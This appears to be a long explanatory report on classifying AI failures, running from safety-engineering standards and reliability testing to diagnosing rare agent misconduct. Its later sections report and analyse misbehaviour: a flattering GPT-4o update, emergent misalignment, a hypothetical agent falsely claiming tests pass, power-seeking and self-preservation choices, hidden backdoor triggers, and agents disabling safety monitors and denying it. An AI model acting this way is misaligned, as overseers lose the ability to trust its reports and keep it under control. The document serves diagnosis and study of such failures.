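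The argument explains many benchmark results but not every sudden change. In the addition network, the loss on unseen pairs also fell abruptly, even though loss is a smooth measure. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) reports tasks on which models stayed at chance level until their general loss fell below a threshold, even under continuous metrics. Neither side's evidence implies that the jumps are random. If the underlying skill improves smoothly, a developer can extrapolate it and predict when the strict score will rise sharply. If the skill itself improves abruptly, the developer would need a measure of hidden progress, like the one for addition, before the ability appears, and nobody has a general method for finding one.

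### Several harmless changes and a flattering model

Some abrupt changes in behaviour come from developers' decisions. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and the new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

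A simple threshold shows how this can happen. Suppose flattery becomes noticeable once the total push towards it exceeds 1, and three changes each add 0.4. Any two add up to 0.8, so testing the changes singly or in pairs would reveal no problem, but all three add up to 1.2. Finding the problem requires testing all three together with a measure that can detect flattery. OpenAI did test the combined model, and the results of its standard evaluations and a trial with users looked good. But it had no specific test for flattery, and it launched the model even though some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off.

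The explanation does not rely on chance. It is plausible but unproven, because OpenAI did not publish results from retraining the model with each change removed one at a time.

### Tracing a behaviour back to training

An easy way to find out when a behaviour arose is to compare checkpoints, the copies of the weights that developers save during training. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) did this for emergent misalignment, the broad misconduct that can follow fine-tuning on insecure code. They fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and on secure code, with two seeds each, and saved a checkpoint about every five steps. Only two models, both with over 200 billion weights, became misaligned with both seeds, and three others did so with one seed.

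The alignment score of Llama 3.1 70B fell by 0.99 with one seed and 2.06 with the other, relative to the version trained on secure code. Only the second fall was statistically significant, but the seed may have changed the strength of the effect rather than whether it happened.

When misconduct appeared, it was usually after the model had learned most of the coding task, so stopping early avoided it. For Qwen3-235B, the last safe checkpoint came at step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other. A stopping point chosen on one run could therefore be too late for another.

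Checkpoints show when a behaviour appeared but not what caused it, and the signs inside them can be misleading. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained models back and forth between misconduct and good behaviour. The apparently rapid return to good behaviour largely disappeared once they controlled for response length, and the abrupt internal shifts that earlier work had linked to misalignment did not consistently accompany it. In the PolyPythias runs, the weight statistics of the two failing models became abnormal long before their scores dropped. But the researchers could predict final performance reliably only after 120,000 of the 143,000 steps, which is too late to save much computation.

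Influence estimates try to name the training examples responsible. They approximate how some behaviour f would change if one example z had been missing:

Δf ≈ (1/n) ∇f · H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here n is the number of examples, ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on example z, which measures how that loss changes as the weights change, and H describes how sharply the training loss curves around the trained weights. Suppose a model has one weight and learns the average of 1, 2, 3 and 10, which is 4. With half the squared error as the loss, H is 1 and the gradient for the 10 is 4 − 10 = −6. The formula predicts that removing the 10 would change the weight by −1.5, to 2.5, while the true new average is 2. The estimate gets closer as the dataset grows, because each example then has less effect on the weights.

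In a language model H has far too many entries to compute, so researchers approximate it. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) did this for models with up to 52 billion weights in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*. Calculating the influence of every training text would have taken too much computation, so they searched a selection. Bae and colleagues (2022) showed in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* that in neural networks the estimates often poorly match the results of actual retraining. The estimates better match the effect of a small adjustment to the existing network, which may be more useful to know about one particular model.

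Controlled retraining is the most direct test, but it takes many training runs because results vary with the random seed. In the study by Chang and colleagues, one model's average vulnerability typically lay 3.44 points from the average for its training text. By a standard rule for sample sizes, detecting a true difference of 3 points between two training texts would take about 21 models trained on each. The researchers cite a figure of about 15,000 hours on an A100 graphics processor for one training run at 7 billion weights. If the spread were the same at that size, the comparison would need some 630,000 hours. Fine-tuning, the short last stage of training, takes far less computing time to repeat, which is why so many controlled experiments study it.

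### Accidental but fixed

Training a model again from the same seed does not reproduce it. Chang and colleagues trained one of their models twice more from its original seed, with identical initial weights and the same text in the same order, so only hardware, software and rounding could differ. The vulnerabilities of these same-seed models had a correlation of 0.844, much closer to the 0.814 for models with different seeds than to the 0.985 for models that shared a single run.

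Yet the effects of chance in the original training run persist through safety training. For each of the 75 original runs, the researchers tried to match a model from one round of safety training with its counterpart from the other, using only the prompts that defeated each. They matched all 75 correctly, and were still right 98% of the time when they used just 50 randomly chosen prompts. Fine-tuning may also preserve chance effects of this kind, since *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) found that a model's activations before fine-tuning could help predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards.

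A property that differs between seeds is a matter of chance for a developer deciding what to train. Once training is finished, the property stays the same from one request to the next, so any remaining uncertainty about it is a lack of knowledge, and enough testing can find it. The testing has to be done on the model people will use, because finding no problems in one training run is weak evidence about another run of the same recipe. A developer who retrains a model to remove an odd failure may get different ones.

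## Are these random faults or design faults in safety engineering?

Engineers who build railway signals, aircraft and chemical plants classify failures by whether they come from physical decay or from the design, which determines the remedy. A spare part protects against wear, but a spare with the same design fault will fail at the same moment as the original. A trained model is hard to classify this way. Its failures come from fixed weights, as a design fault would, yet people can often measure how frequently they occur without being able to predict which request will fail next.

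### Two classes of failure

IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), is the general international standard for electronic systems that protect people. It defines a random hardware failure as one that occurs at an unpredictable time because of decay in the hardware, such as a corroded contact. ISO 26262, the corresponding standard for road vehicles, adds that these failures follow a probability distribution. If a manufacturer runs 10,000 relays for 1,000 hours each and ten fail, the rate is about one failure per million hours, although nobody knows which relay will fail next.

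*Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC, 2024) reproduces IEC 61508's definition of a systematic failure as one "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause". Only a change to the design, manufacturing process, operating procedures or something similar can remove such a failure. ISO 26262 has nearly the same definition. Suppose a program that controls a valve cannot store pressure readings above 255. Every copy fails whenever the pressure passes 255, even on a new computer. Software does not corrode, so both IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 treat its failures as systematic.

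Engineers manage random hardware failures by estimating failure rates and adding redundant devices. If two independent devices each fail on 1 in 1,000 demands (occasions when they have to act), both fail on 1 in a million. IEC 61508 sets limits on failure rates through four safety integrity levels, or SILs. For a function that acts only when needed, such as an emergency shutdown, SIL 1 allows a failure on between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 demands, and SIL 4 allows between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000.

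Redundancy does not help against a systematic fault, because two computers running the same program will both make the same mistake. Developers instead have to specify, review and test more rigorously as the required safety integrity level rises. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft of the standard's next edition, states that the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified". It still lets developers claim to have met the numerical target if they have followed all the requirements. The failure probability claimed for software is therefore based on how carefully people worked rather than on measurement.

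Civil aviation makes the same division. Pai (2025) explains in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* that aircraft designers assign maximum failure probabilities to hardware and levels of development rigour to software. Pai wants to extend the numerical limits to learned components, which reopens an old dispute about whether failure probabilities can apply to software.

### Can a program have a failure rate?

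Bev Littlewood, a professor of software engineering, has argued for decades that software failures can be described with probability. *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)* (Ricque, 2015) replies to a mailing-list message in which Littlewood agreed that a program which fails in certain circumstances will always fail when exactly those circumstances recur. But nobody knows when they will recur, so the people who depend on the program can't predict when it will fail. Littlewood considers probability the only way to quantify that uncertainty.

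If the pressure passes 255 on one day in 1,000, the valve program fails on one day in 1,000. In another plant, where the pressure passes 255 every afternoon, the same program fails daily. The failure rate therefore depends on the setting as well as the program.

Ricque, an engineer at a defence company, objected that every such failure has a definite source: the program does not meet its specification, the specification overlooked a situation, or the hardware failed. A single probability mixes all three. That is true, and the engineer repairing the system needs to know the source, but a plant manager deciding whether to rely on it needs the combined figure.

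Daniels and Tudor (2022) make a stronger objection in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*. The usual arithmetic assumes that a program is equally likely to succeed every time it runs, but most programs store information from earlier runs. A program might add 1 to a counter each time and go wrong when the counter passes 65,535. It would work 65,535 times and fail on the next run. The outside world changes too. A program that cannot handle 29 February could run from 1 March 2016 through 28 February 2020, or 35,040 hours, without a fault and fail the next day.

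Daniels and Tudor prefer the approach of the aviation software standard DO-178C, which does not assign failure rates to software. They report that no airliner in passenger service has been lost because software developed to this standard or its predecessor failed to meet its requirements. Where software contributed to accidents, the requirements were unsafe. For example, the Boeing 737 MAX software followed its specification when it pushed the aircraft's nose down after a sensor failed. Daniels and Tudor recommend better requirements and formal methods, which use mathematical proof to show that a program matches its specification. Tudor's company sells a formal methods tool.

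The two sides disagree mainly about how often real software is simple enough for the arithmetic to apply. Its conditions do not hold for the counter or the leap year, and its defenders list those conditions themselves. Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, requires each run to start from a known state, and concludes that establishing the reliability of an operating system this way is close to infeasible. Daniels and Tudor accept that the assumption may hold for a simple safety interlock with no stored information.

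A language model meets the starting-state condition better than much ordinary software does. Its weights stay the same between requests, so a new conversation with no saved memory always starts from the same model, apart from server conditions such as batch size. An agent that keeps notes and edits files does not meet the condition. The critics' alternative, proof, is harder to apply to a language model because it needs a specification, and nobody can write down in advance what counts as a correct answer to every request a chatbot will receive. ISO/IEC lists the lack of a prior specification among the problems of checking AI systems.

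### What failure-free testing can show

If a system fails on a fraction p of demands, and demands are independent, the chance that it gets through n of them without failing is

(1 − p)^n

A system that fails 1 time in 1,000 has a 0.999^3,000, or about 5%, chance of passing 3,000 tests in a row, and a system that fails more often has a smaller chance. If a system passes all 3,000, testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. With 4,600 tests, the chance of passing falls to 1%, which gives 99% confidence. Ladkin gives the general rule that showing a failure rate below p takes 3/p failure-free demands for 95% confidence and 4.6/p for 99%.

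The table in IEC 61508 that Daniels and Tudor reproduce is ten times stricter. SIL 3 covers failure rates between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, and the table lists 30,000 and 46,000 demands for it, which is enough to support a rate of 1 in 10,000.

Daniels and Tudor say that testers who see a failure must start again, but this is necessary only if the developers change the system. If the system stays the same, the calculation can allow for failures. One failure in about 4,700 demands supports the same claim, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. If the developers fix the fault or retrain the model, the earlier runs tested a different system.

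All of this applies only if future inputs come from the same distribution as the tested ones. Ladkin gives the example of software with a hidden maintenance mode that a particular combination of inputs switches on. Years of records from one site might never contain that combination. At a new site where the combination occasionally occurs, the software fails, although the inputs at the two sites are otherwise identical. In another case, developers assured assessors that a program did not depend on GPS signals. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly.

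People who test language models have an even harder time meeting this condition. Users find new purposes for a chatbot, and developers connect it to new tools. Attackers search deliberately for inputs that cause failures, so the share of such inputs in the tests is a poor guide to how often attackers will find them. Testers also have to notice every failure, and a wrong answer that looks plausible may pass as a success. A popular chatbot can easily receive 3 million requests. If none failed, that would be enough to support a claim that the failure rate is below 1 in a million, but a person or a program would have to judge every answer correctly.

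Testing also becomes less productive as a system improves. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives figures for a military-style command and control program whose developers fixed each fault as it appeared. After 6,380 units of running time, the expected time to the next failure was 289 units. After 74,364 units, it was 1,054, so nearly 12 times as much testing had made the program less than four times as reliable. The faults that cause failures most often show up first, and the remaining ones rarely cause failures. In some large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

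They also calculated what a period without failures means to somebody who knows nothing else about the system. After t_0 hours without a failure, the chance of surviving a further t hours is

t_0 / (t_0 + t)

After a system has run for 1,000 hours without failure, there is a 50% chance that it will run for another 1,000 and a 9% chance that it will run for another 10,000. Critical aircraft systems often have a target of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. For a 50% chance of a billion more hours without failure, testers would need to have already seen a billion, which is about 114,000 years. Testing many copies at once takes less time, but Daniels and Tudor point out that running a million copies for an hour each does not show that one copy will run for two hours.

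### Where learned components belong

Engineers have proposed several ways to fit machine learning into these classes. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), by Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues from the aviation, rail and car industries, calls learning algorithms "fundamentally stochastic" and ordinary software essentially deterministic. It puts probabilistic assessment first among the main challenges of certifying learned systems.

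That description fits training better than it fits the finished model. The group lists three errors that come with learning. The network's design may be unable to represent the true relationship between inputs and answers, the training examples are only a sample, and the training procedure may stop short of the best weights. Chance affects the last two, as the differences between models trained with different seeds show. But all three errors are fixed when training ends, so the failures they cause are systematic under the IEC definition.

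Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, note that machine learning fits a statistical model to data, so even a perfectly programmed model will make some errors. They therefore want to count those errors toward the allowance for dangerous random failures. A SIL 1 function may fail on up to 1 demand in 10, and they suggest splitting this 0.1 into 0.05 for the hardware and 0.05 for the algorithm.

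Their worked example is a system that sorts objects into "left" and "right" by a single measurement. They split the algorithm's 0.05 again, allowing 0.025 for objects that fall on the wrong side of the boundary and 0.025 for the risk that the training sample was misleading about the measurements. If the measurements of "left" objects follow a bell curve whose mean and spread are known exactly, a boundary 1.96 standard deviations above the mean puts 2.5% of these objects on the wrong side. If engineers have to estimate the mean and spread from 100 examples, the boundary has to move to about 2.6 estimated standard deviations to meet the same limits. The allowance for random failures then covers missing knowledge as well as chance.

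The calculation depends on knowing that the measurements follow a bell curve, which Braband and Schäbe say nobody can take for granted in practice. Nobody has such a formula for a neural network working on images or text. Braband and Schäbe leave even a simple version of the problem, with points on a flat surface and an unknown pattern, as a challenge for researchers. Meanwhile, they say engineers can avoid a full safety assessment of the AI by using it only where its mistakes are harmless, or by adding a simple conventional system that checks its decisions and blocks dangerous ones.

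Other engineers see the failures of learned components as ordinary design faults. In a mailing-list discussion, Bruce Hunter argued that machine-learning failures trace back deterministically to the learning process, the environment and the data. Ladkin (2019), in *Failure Modes in ML*, questioned whether these failures are deterministic, since a network performs trillions of calculations with rounded numbers and nobody can work out the combined effect. Later work on language-model servers favours Hunter on this point, because the rounding became repeatable when engineers fixed the order of the additions.

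Pai applies Littlewood's argument to learned models. A trained image classifier always gives the same response to the same image, so each response is consistently right or consistently wrong. The failure probability is the total frequency of the inputs it gets wrong:

P(failure) = Σ_x 1[f(x) is wrong] · P(x)

Here P(x) is how often input x occurs, and the bracket is 1 if the model's response f(x) is wrong and 0 if it is right. If 1,000 scenes are equally common and the classifier is wrong on three, its failure probability is 0.3%.

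A language model that samples its tokens may answer the same request correctly in one run and wrongly in the next. Pai's formula can be extended to this case by replacing the 0 or 1 with q(x), the chance that the model fails on request x. Suppose q(x) is 0.5 for 1% of requests and 1 for another 0.5%. Each group adds 0.5 percentage points to the overall failure rate. A user who can recognise a wrong answer can retry a request from the first group, and four attempts will include a right answer about 94% of the time, but retrying doesn't help with the second group.

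Strictly by the definitions, neither kind is a random hardware failure, because nothing has decayed. Even an unlucky token is sampled from probabilities that the weights produced, and the developers chose to use sampling. Only a change to the weights, the prompt or the settings can alter the odds. The failures are therefore systematic in origin, but some can still occur at a steady rate and be reduced by repetition, as random hardware failures can.

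ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), a specification for AI in road vehicles, adds a class called output insufficiencies to the existing systematic errors and random hardware errors. For example, a pedestrian detector may miss a person in a dark coat at dusk even though its program contains no mistakes and its hardware is sound. The earlier standard ISO 21448 already covered performance limits of this kind.

The new class is useful because it suggests different remedies. Searching the code for a bug would find nothing, but engineers can collect more images taken at dusk, add a radar or restrict where the car may drive itself. Putting the misses in this class does not show whether they are scattered or clustered, which determines whether a second look would help. A model that pursued an aim its developers did not intend would be even harder to place in any of these classes.

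### The standards in late 2026

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 is still in force, and Braband and Schäbe note that it recommends against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above. This provision concerns systems that reconfigure themselves after a fault. The standard gives little guidance on a learned component that performs the safety function itself.

Voting closed on 13 November 2026 for several parts of the third edition of IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), including the software requirements. The new edition puts its guidance on data-driven systems in a separate annex. It also revises the annex on proven software, which contains the failure-free testing figures, and introduces requirements on common cause failures, in which a single cause defeats several components. The 2025 draft added definitions for classes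 of AI technology. The 61508 Association expects the new edition in early 2027 (*Standards Development*).

TR 5469, the ISO/IEC report on functional safety and AI, is still current. As a technical report, it provides information but sets no requirements. ISO/IEC plans to replace it with a series of technical specifications numbered 22440, which has the same scope according to BSI, the British standards body. ISO/IEC plans to put requirements in the first part. The part containing examples was still a committee draft when ISO/IEC closed the comment period on 11 April 2026.

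### Twelve images and a patch of glare

Pai's main example is an aircraft system that warns pilots who are about to taxi into a closed area. A camera films the ground ahead, and a neural network looks for No Entry signs. As the aircraft approaches a sign, the network examines 12 images. The system confirms the sign if the network detects it in at least six of them, so seven or more misses mean a missed sign. An earlier safety analysis had allowed 4 such failures in 10,000 flights. Because a flight passes two signs on average, Pai halves this to a target of 2 in 10,000 signs.

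If the network misses the sign in each image with probability p, and the misses are independent, the chance of failure is

P(7 or more misses) = Σ_{i=7}^{12} C(12, i) p^i (1 − p)^(12−i)

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. At p = 0.1, the result is about 0.5 in 10,000, a quarter of the limit. At p = 0.124, it reaches the limit. Pai therefore requires the network to miss the sign in no more than 10% of images.

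If misses are independent, the chance of missing the sign in all 12 images is 0.1^12, or 1 in a trillion. But suppose the network misses signs only when there is glare from a low sun, which affects one approach in ten, and that it then misses the sign in every image. The miss rate per image is still 10%, so a test on shuffled images would give the same result. Yet the chance of missing all 12 is now 1 in 10, which is 500 times the limit for the whole system.

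A much rarer shared cause would still break the limit. If glare hid the sign on one approach in 100, and the network missed about 9% of images on the other approaches, the miss rate per image would again be 10%. The system would fail on about 1% of approaches, 50 times the limit. It could meet the limit only if such glare occurred on fewer than 2 approaches in 10,000.

Pai accepts that successive images of the same scene are not independent. The paper uses independence only to set the requirements, and engineers must then check the system on realistic sequences, including its failure rate per flight. This division is sensible. Pai also argues that the requirements are safe because random behaviour lies between perfect behaviour and constant failure, but this does not follow, since a network with a 10% miss rate can do far worse over a whole approach than the random model predicts. Passing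 the test on single images therefore does not show that the system will meet the limit per flight.

The two tests also need different kinds of data. Pai calculates that about 26,400 independent images would be enough to estimate the miss rate per image to within 0.012. If testers collected the images in sequences of 12, they would come from only about 2,200 approaches, and would amount to only about 2,200 independent observations if the images in each sequence succeed or fail together. Showing directly that the failure rate per approach is below 2 in 10,000, at 95% confidence, would take 15,000 approaches without a missed sign.

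The same problem affects backup systems that different teams build separately. Littlewood and Strigini explain that such programs still tend to fail together because some inputs are harder than others for every team. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each of two programs has a 50% chance of failing on a hard input and never fails on the rest. Each program fails 0.5% of the time. If their failures were independent, both would fail on 0.0025% of inputs, but both fail on 0.25%, 100 times as often. Daniels and Tudor recount a well-known experiment by Knight and Leveson (1986), in which separately written programs failed together substantially more often than independence would predict. A later analysis of the same data still found that a majority vote among three versions was five to nine times as reliable as one version. Backups therefore help, but by much less than multiplying the failure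 rates would suggest. Language models from different companies also share many of their errors. Retrying an agent's run has the same limit, as the software repair experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues showed.

Testers can look for a shared cause without knowing what it is by counting failures in groups. In the braking example, both versions of the network miss 1.2 images per approach on average. If the misses are independent, the variance of that count is 12 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 1.08. If they all come from glare, it is 12.96, because every approach has either 12 misses or none. A few hundred approaches would be plenty to distinguish the two cases, but would probably not reveal a cause that appears once in 10,000 approaches.

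Once the engineers find that glare is the cause, they can fit a hood to the camera, train the network on images with a low sun, or tell pilots not to rely on the warning in those conditions, but taking a thirteenth image would not help.

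## How should rare misconduct by an AI agent be classed?

The taxiing engineers can fit a hood to the camera only because they know glare is the cause. When an agent breaks a rule in one run out of many, nobody may know why, yet its developers still have to choose a remedy. They might correct a misunderstanding, guard against bad luck or start to suspect the model's aims. The engineering standards offer little help because they were written for relays and valve programs, which have no aims.

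### What the classes mean

Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) divided the risks from advanced AI into four areas in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. In misuse, a user deliberately gets the system to cause harm. In misalignment, the system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. In a mistake, the system does not know that its output will lead to harm. For example, an agent running a power grid might burn out a transmission line because it does not know that the line needs maintenance. Structural risks arise from the interaction of many people, organisations and AI systems, where changing any one of them would not have prevented the harm.

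The areas are meant to group risks that need similar remedies. Developers can counter misuse by restricting access to dangerous abilities. For misalignment, Shah and colleagues propose training the model under better supervision and monitoring its actions as if it were an untrusted insider. They expect ordinary testing to work about as well against an AI system's mistakes as against people's. They leave mistakes out of the rest of their paper because they think severe harm from them is much less likely. A developer who wrongly treats a misaligned act as a mistake may therefore omit the monitoring.

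"Knowingly" has a very broad meaning here. It covers biases the model has learned as a kind of instinct and cases where training has taught it that a harmful action is good, so misalignment in this sense doesn't require a secret plan. Shah and colleagues also accept that the areas overlap and don't cover every risk.

The category "accident" belongs to a different scheme. When Hägele and colleagues forecast industrial accidents from AI, they meant failures that vary from run to run, regardless of what the model knew. The same failure can therefore be classed differently under the two schemes. If an agent has all the evidence that a task failed and still reports success, but only in one run out of fifty, the report is misaligned under the first scheme and an accident under the second.

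### Consistent answers that no longer match the world

Kinne (2026), in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, proposes a third kind of failure, called epistemic drift, that falls between scattered errors and the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. The model's answers agree with one another and pass the standard checks, but move further and further from the truth in one direction.

Suppose a hospital's assistant recommends a dose of 10 mg in all 100 test runs, and the medical guideline later changes to 5 mg. If the testers keep the old answer key, they will measure no bias and no variance, although the assistant is now wrong every time. Test results can also stop matching the assistant's performance when a developer updates the model and the hospital relies on tests of the old version.

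Kinne accepts the finding that errors become more scattered on harder tasks but rejects the policy conclusion that organisations should concentrate on preventing accidents rather than on constraining wrong goals. The measure works only where there is a known correct answer, and many of the situations regulators worry about have none. Kinne adds that peer reviewers at a machine learning conference check whether the mathematics is right, not whether it supports a claim about governance.

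The objection is sound, though Hägele and colleagues acknowledged the same limit. But the measure can detect drift if the answer key is up to date. The hospital's assistant would then show a large error, all of it bias. To detect such drift, testers need fresh correct answers sampled from current use.

Kinne has founded a company around a method for detecting drift, but the article contains no measured case of drift. The closest evidence is a study of nearly 1,000 AI medical devices cleared by the US regulator, in which 43% of recall events came within a year of authorisation. Recalls were disproportionately common among devices that had skipped clinical trials. Devices that fail so soon may have been unfit from the start, rather than becoming unfit through drift.

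### An agent that reports a failed task as finished

Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts at various software repairs and completes none of them. It admits this 97 times. The other three times, it tells the user that all the tests pass.

The three wrong reports could be mistakes if the program that runs the tests cuts off long logs, so that the agent never saw the line reporting a failure. They could be accidents if the agent saw the failure but an unlucky draw of tokens produced the wrong report. They could come from a misaligned aim if training rewarded finished tasks and the agent learned to claim success. Drift would fit if three of the projects had recently added new tests and the agent still counted only the old ones. Each explanation predicts different results when an investigator changes the conditions of a run.

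| | Prompt reworded | Incentive to finish removed | Run replayed from just before the report | Activations read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake | Little change | Little change | Same false report nearly every time | No sign that the task failed |
| Accident | Rate moves up or down without a pattern | No steady effect | False report in a few replays of any run | Signs of failure, and no steady pull towards claiming success |
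| Misaligned aim | Rate persists while the incentive does | Rate falls | False reports recur, perhaps mostly where they are hard to check | Signs of failure while the agent claims success |
| Drift | Little change | Little change | Same false report nearly every time | No sign that the task failed |

Mistake and drift have the same predictions in the table because in both cases the agent lacks a fact. An investigator can tell them apart by finding which fact corrects the agent's behaviour. A mistaken agent would need to see the complete log, while a drifting agent would need to learn that the definition of "all tests" had changed.

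Rewording the prompt is easy, but a rate this low is hard to measure. Three false reports in 100 runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.6% to 8.5%. If the rate stayed at 3% after the rewording, a second batch of 100 runs would still contain one false report or none about a fifth of the time, and an investigator might wrongly credit the new wording. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 3% to 1%, the investigator would need about 770 runs with each wording.

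To remove the incentive, the investigator could delete a line stating that only finished tasks count, and add that an honest report of failure earns full credit. Because this also changes the prompt's wording, a third version should change as many words while keeping the incentive. The test is worth running because Vaid traced much of the first cheating in agent teams to one line like the deleted one. But if the behaviour stays the same, the investigator has learned little, since training may have built the incentive into the weights, and editing the prompt would not remove it.

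Replaying gives more information per run. For each of the three bad runs, the investigator keeps everything up to the final message and generates that message several hundred times. If one run produces a false report in 95% of replays and the other two in 2%, the three reports probably don't share a single cause.

Activations might show whether the agent had the information that the tests had failed. An investigator could train a probe to distinguish failed tests from passed ones and apply it while the agent writes its report. If the probe indicates failure, cut-off logs are not the explanation. The agent still may not have been lying, because probes can find information that has no effect on a model's output. The probe would also have to work on the kinds of task the agent was doing, and many probes do not transfer well.

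Another easy check is to look at the tasks the agent did complete. If its false reports of success are accidents, it should sometimes make the opposite error and report a finished task as failed, whereas an agent aiming to appear successful should not. This evidence is only suggestive, because a model trained mostly on positive progress reports could lean towards reporting success without aiming at anything.

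### Results that leave the classes undecided

A small calculation shows why the classes can all be partly right. Suppose the report comes down to a single draw between "passed" and "failed" at temperature 1. If "passed" has a 3% chance, its score is lower than that of "failed" by ln(97/3), or about 3.5. If the line about finished tasks had added 1 to the score of "passed", the chance without that line would be 1.1%.

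The incentive has therefore nearly tripled the rate of false reports, but chance still determines which runs contain one. An investigator who replayed the runs would correctly see an accident, and one who removed the incentive would correctly see a misaligned tendency that affects how many runs go wrong. Under the broad definition from Shah and colleagues, a learned push towards claiming success can count as misalignment even if the agent never reasons about deceiving anybody.

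Other combinations are harder to interpret. If the rate falls without the incentive but the probe finds no sign of failure, the agent may have made a mistake with a misaligned cause, reading the logs less carefully when it had a reason to finish. A rate that changes with every rewording is consistent with either an accident or an aim that depends on context. If false reports disappear during the investigation, the fault may be gone, or the agent may behave differently when its prompt resembles a test.

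### Forecasting the rate without the cause

Developers often cannot wait for an explanation before releasing a model, so they need to know how often the behaviour will occur at a larger scale. A request that has never caused bad behaviour may still have a small chance of doing so, which Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call its elicitation probability in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They estimate it by sampling many answers to the same request, or by directly calculating the model's probability of giving one particular bad answer.

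Let Q(n) be the level that only one request in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that for large n it approximately follows

−ln Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

and they fit the constants C and k to the ten highest probabilities in a test set. Suppose one request in 100 has a probability above 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 0.1%. The left side is 9.2 in the first case and 6.9 in the second, so it shrinks by a quarter when n grows tenfold. Continuing the pattern, one request in 10,000 should exceed 0.56%, and one in 100,000 should exceed 2%. A test that ran each of 1,000 requests once would probably have shown no bad behaviour at all.

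Small probabilities also add up over many requests. If each request has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing the behaviour, there is a 63% chance that it will appear at least once in 10,000 requests.

Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 sets of standing instructions, each setting up an assistant for some job. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now long superseded, questions with two possible actions, one of which would increase its power, keep it running or move its weights elsewhere. They used 100 to 1,000 sets of instructions to forecast the highest probability of a bad choice among up to 90,000 sets. The forecasts were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. When no instructions in the test set made the bad choice more likely than not, which is when a developer most needs a forecast, the average error was 0.14.

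In separate experiments on requests for dangerous information, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true highest probability in 72% of cases. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell-curve method. A forecast that is too low is more dangerous than one that is too high, because it makes a model look safer than it is.

The method doesn't require knowing whether the behaviour is a mistake, an accident or an aim. But it assumes that the test requests come from the same source as the real ones, and that the highest probabilities in the test already follow the same curve as those beyond it. The experiments covered only multiple-choice questions and specific harmful answers, at up to 1,000 times the size of the test.

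A hidden trigger can break both assumptions. Suppose a model almost always misbehaves when a request contains a certain phrase, and otherwise almost never does. If the phrase occurs in one request in 50,000, a test of 1,000 requests has a 2% chance of including it. In the other 98% of tests, the forecaster fits a smooth curve to harmless requests, and the forecast misses the sharp rise in misbehaviour that the phrase causes. A million real requests would include the phrase about 20 times. If the trigger is something that does not exist yet, such as a future date or a new tool, no sample of present requests can contain it.

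The forecast is more likely to succeed if phrases similar to the trigger each raise the probability of misconduct a little, because the test can then detect the start of the rise. A planted trigger may not have this gradual effect. According to NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*, Anthropic expects narrowly targeted bad behaviour, such as a backdoor created by tampering with the training data, to be especially hard to catch.

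### How developers classed their own cases in 2026

On 20 October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two cases from its internal coding work, which The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*. One agent, told not to send chat messages, decided that this also covered safety alerts and suppressed them. Another removed a safety monitor while copying code and later wrongly denied it. OpenAI did not rank either case among its most severe. It said that both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards but took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them.

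OpenAI suggested that this could be "benign" over-persistence but said it did not yet have a "satisfying explanation" (The Pulse of NH, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). It was still deciding between excessive zeal in following instructions and a tendency to evade monitoring (The Korea Times, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors*, 2026). OpenAI had also seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off, so one-off bad luck is an unlikely explanation, but either zeal or evasion could still be the cause.

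The agents had considered the safeguards, but the first case still looks like a mistake about how far an instruction extended. The false denial is harder to explain. Persistence can explain why an agent clears an obstacle, but it doesn't explain why the agent then misreports having done so. An agent can, however, lose track of its own actions during a long task.

To help distinguish over-literal obedience from evasion of monitoring, developers could give agents the same ambiguous instruction in tasks that involve safety alerts and in tasks that involve another automatic message, such as a daily sales summary. Over-literal agents should suppress both about equally often. If agents mainly suppressed the safety alerts, that would be evidence of a tendency to avoid monitoring. OpenAI is developing tests for such a tendency.

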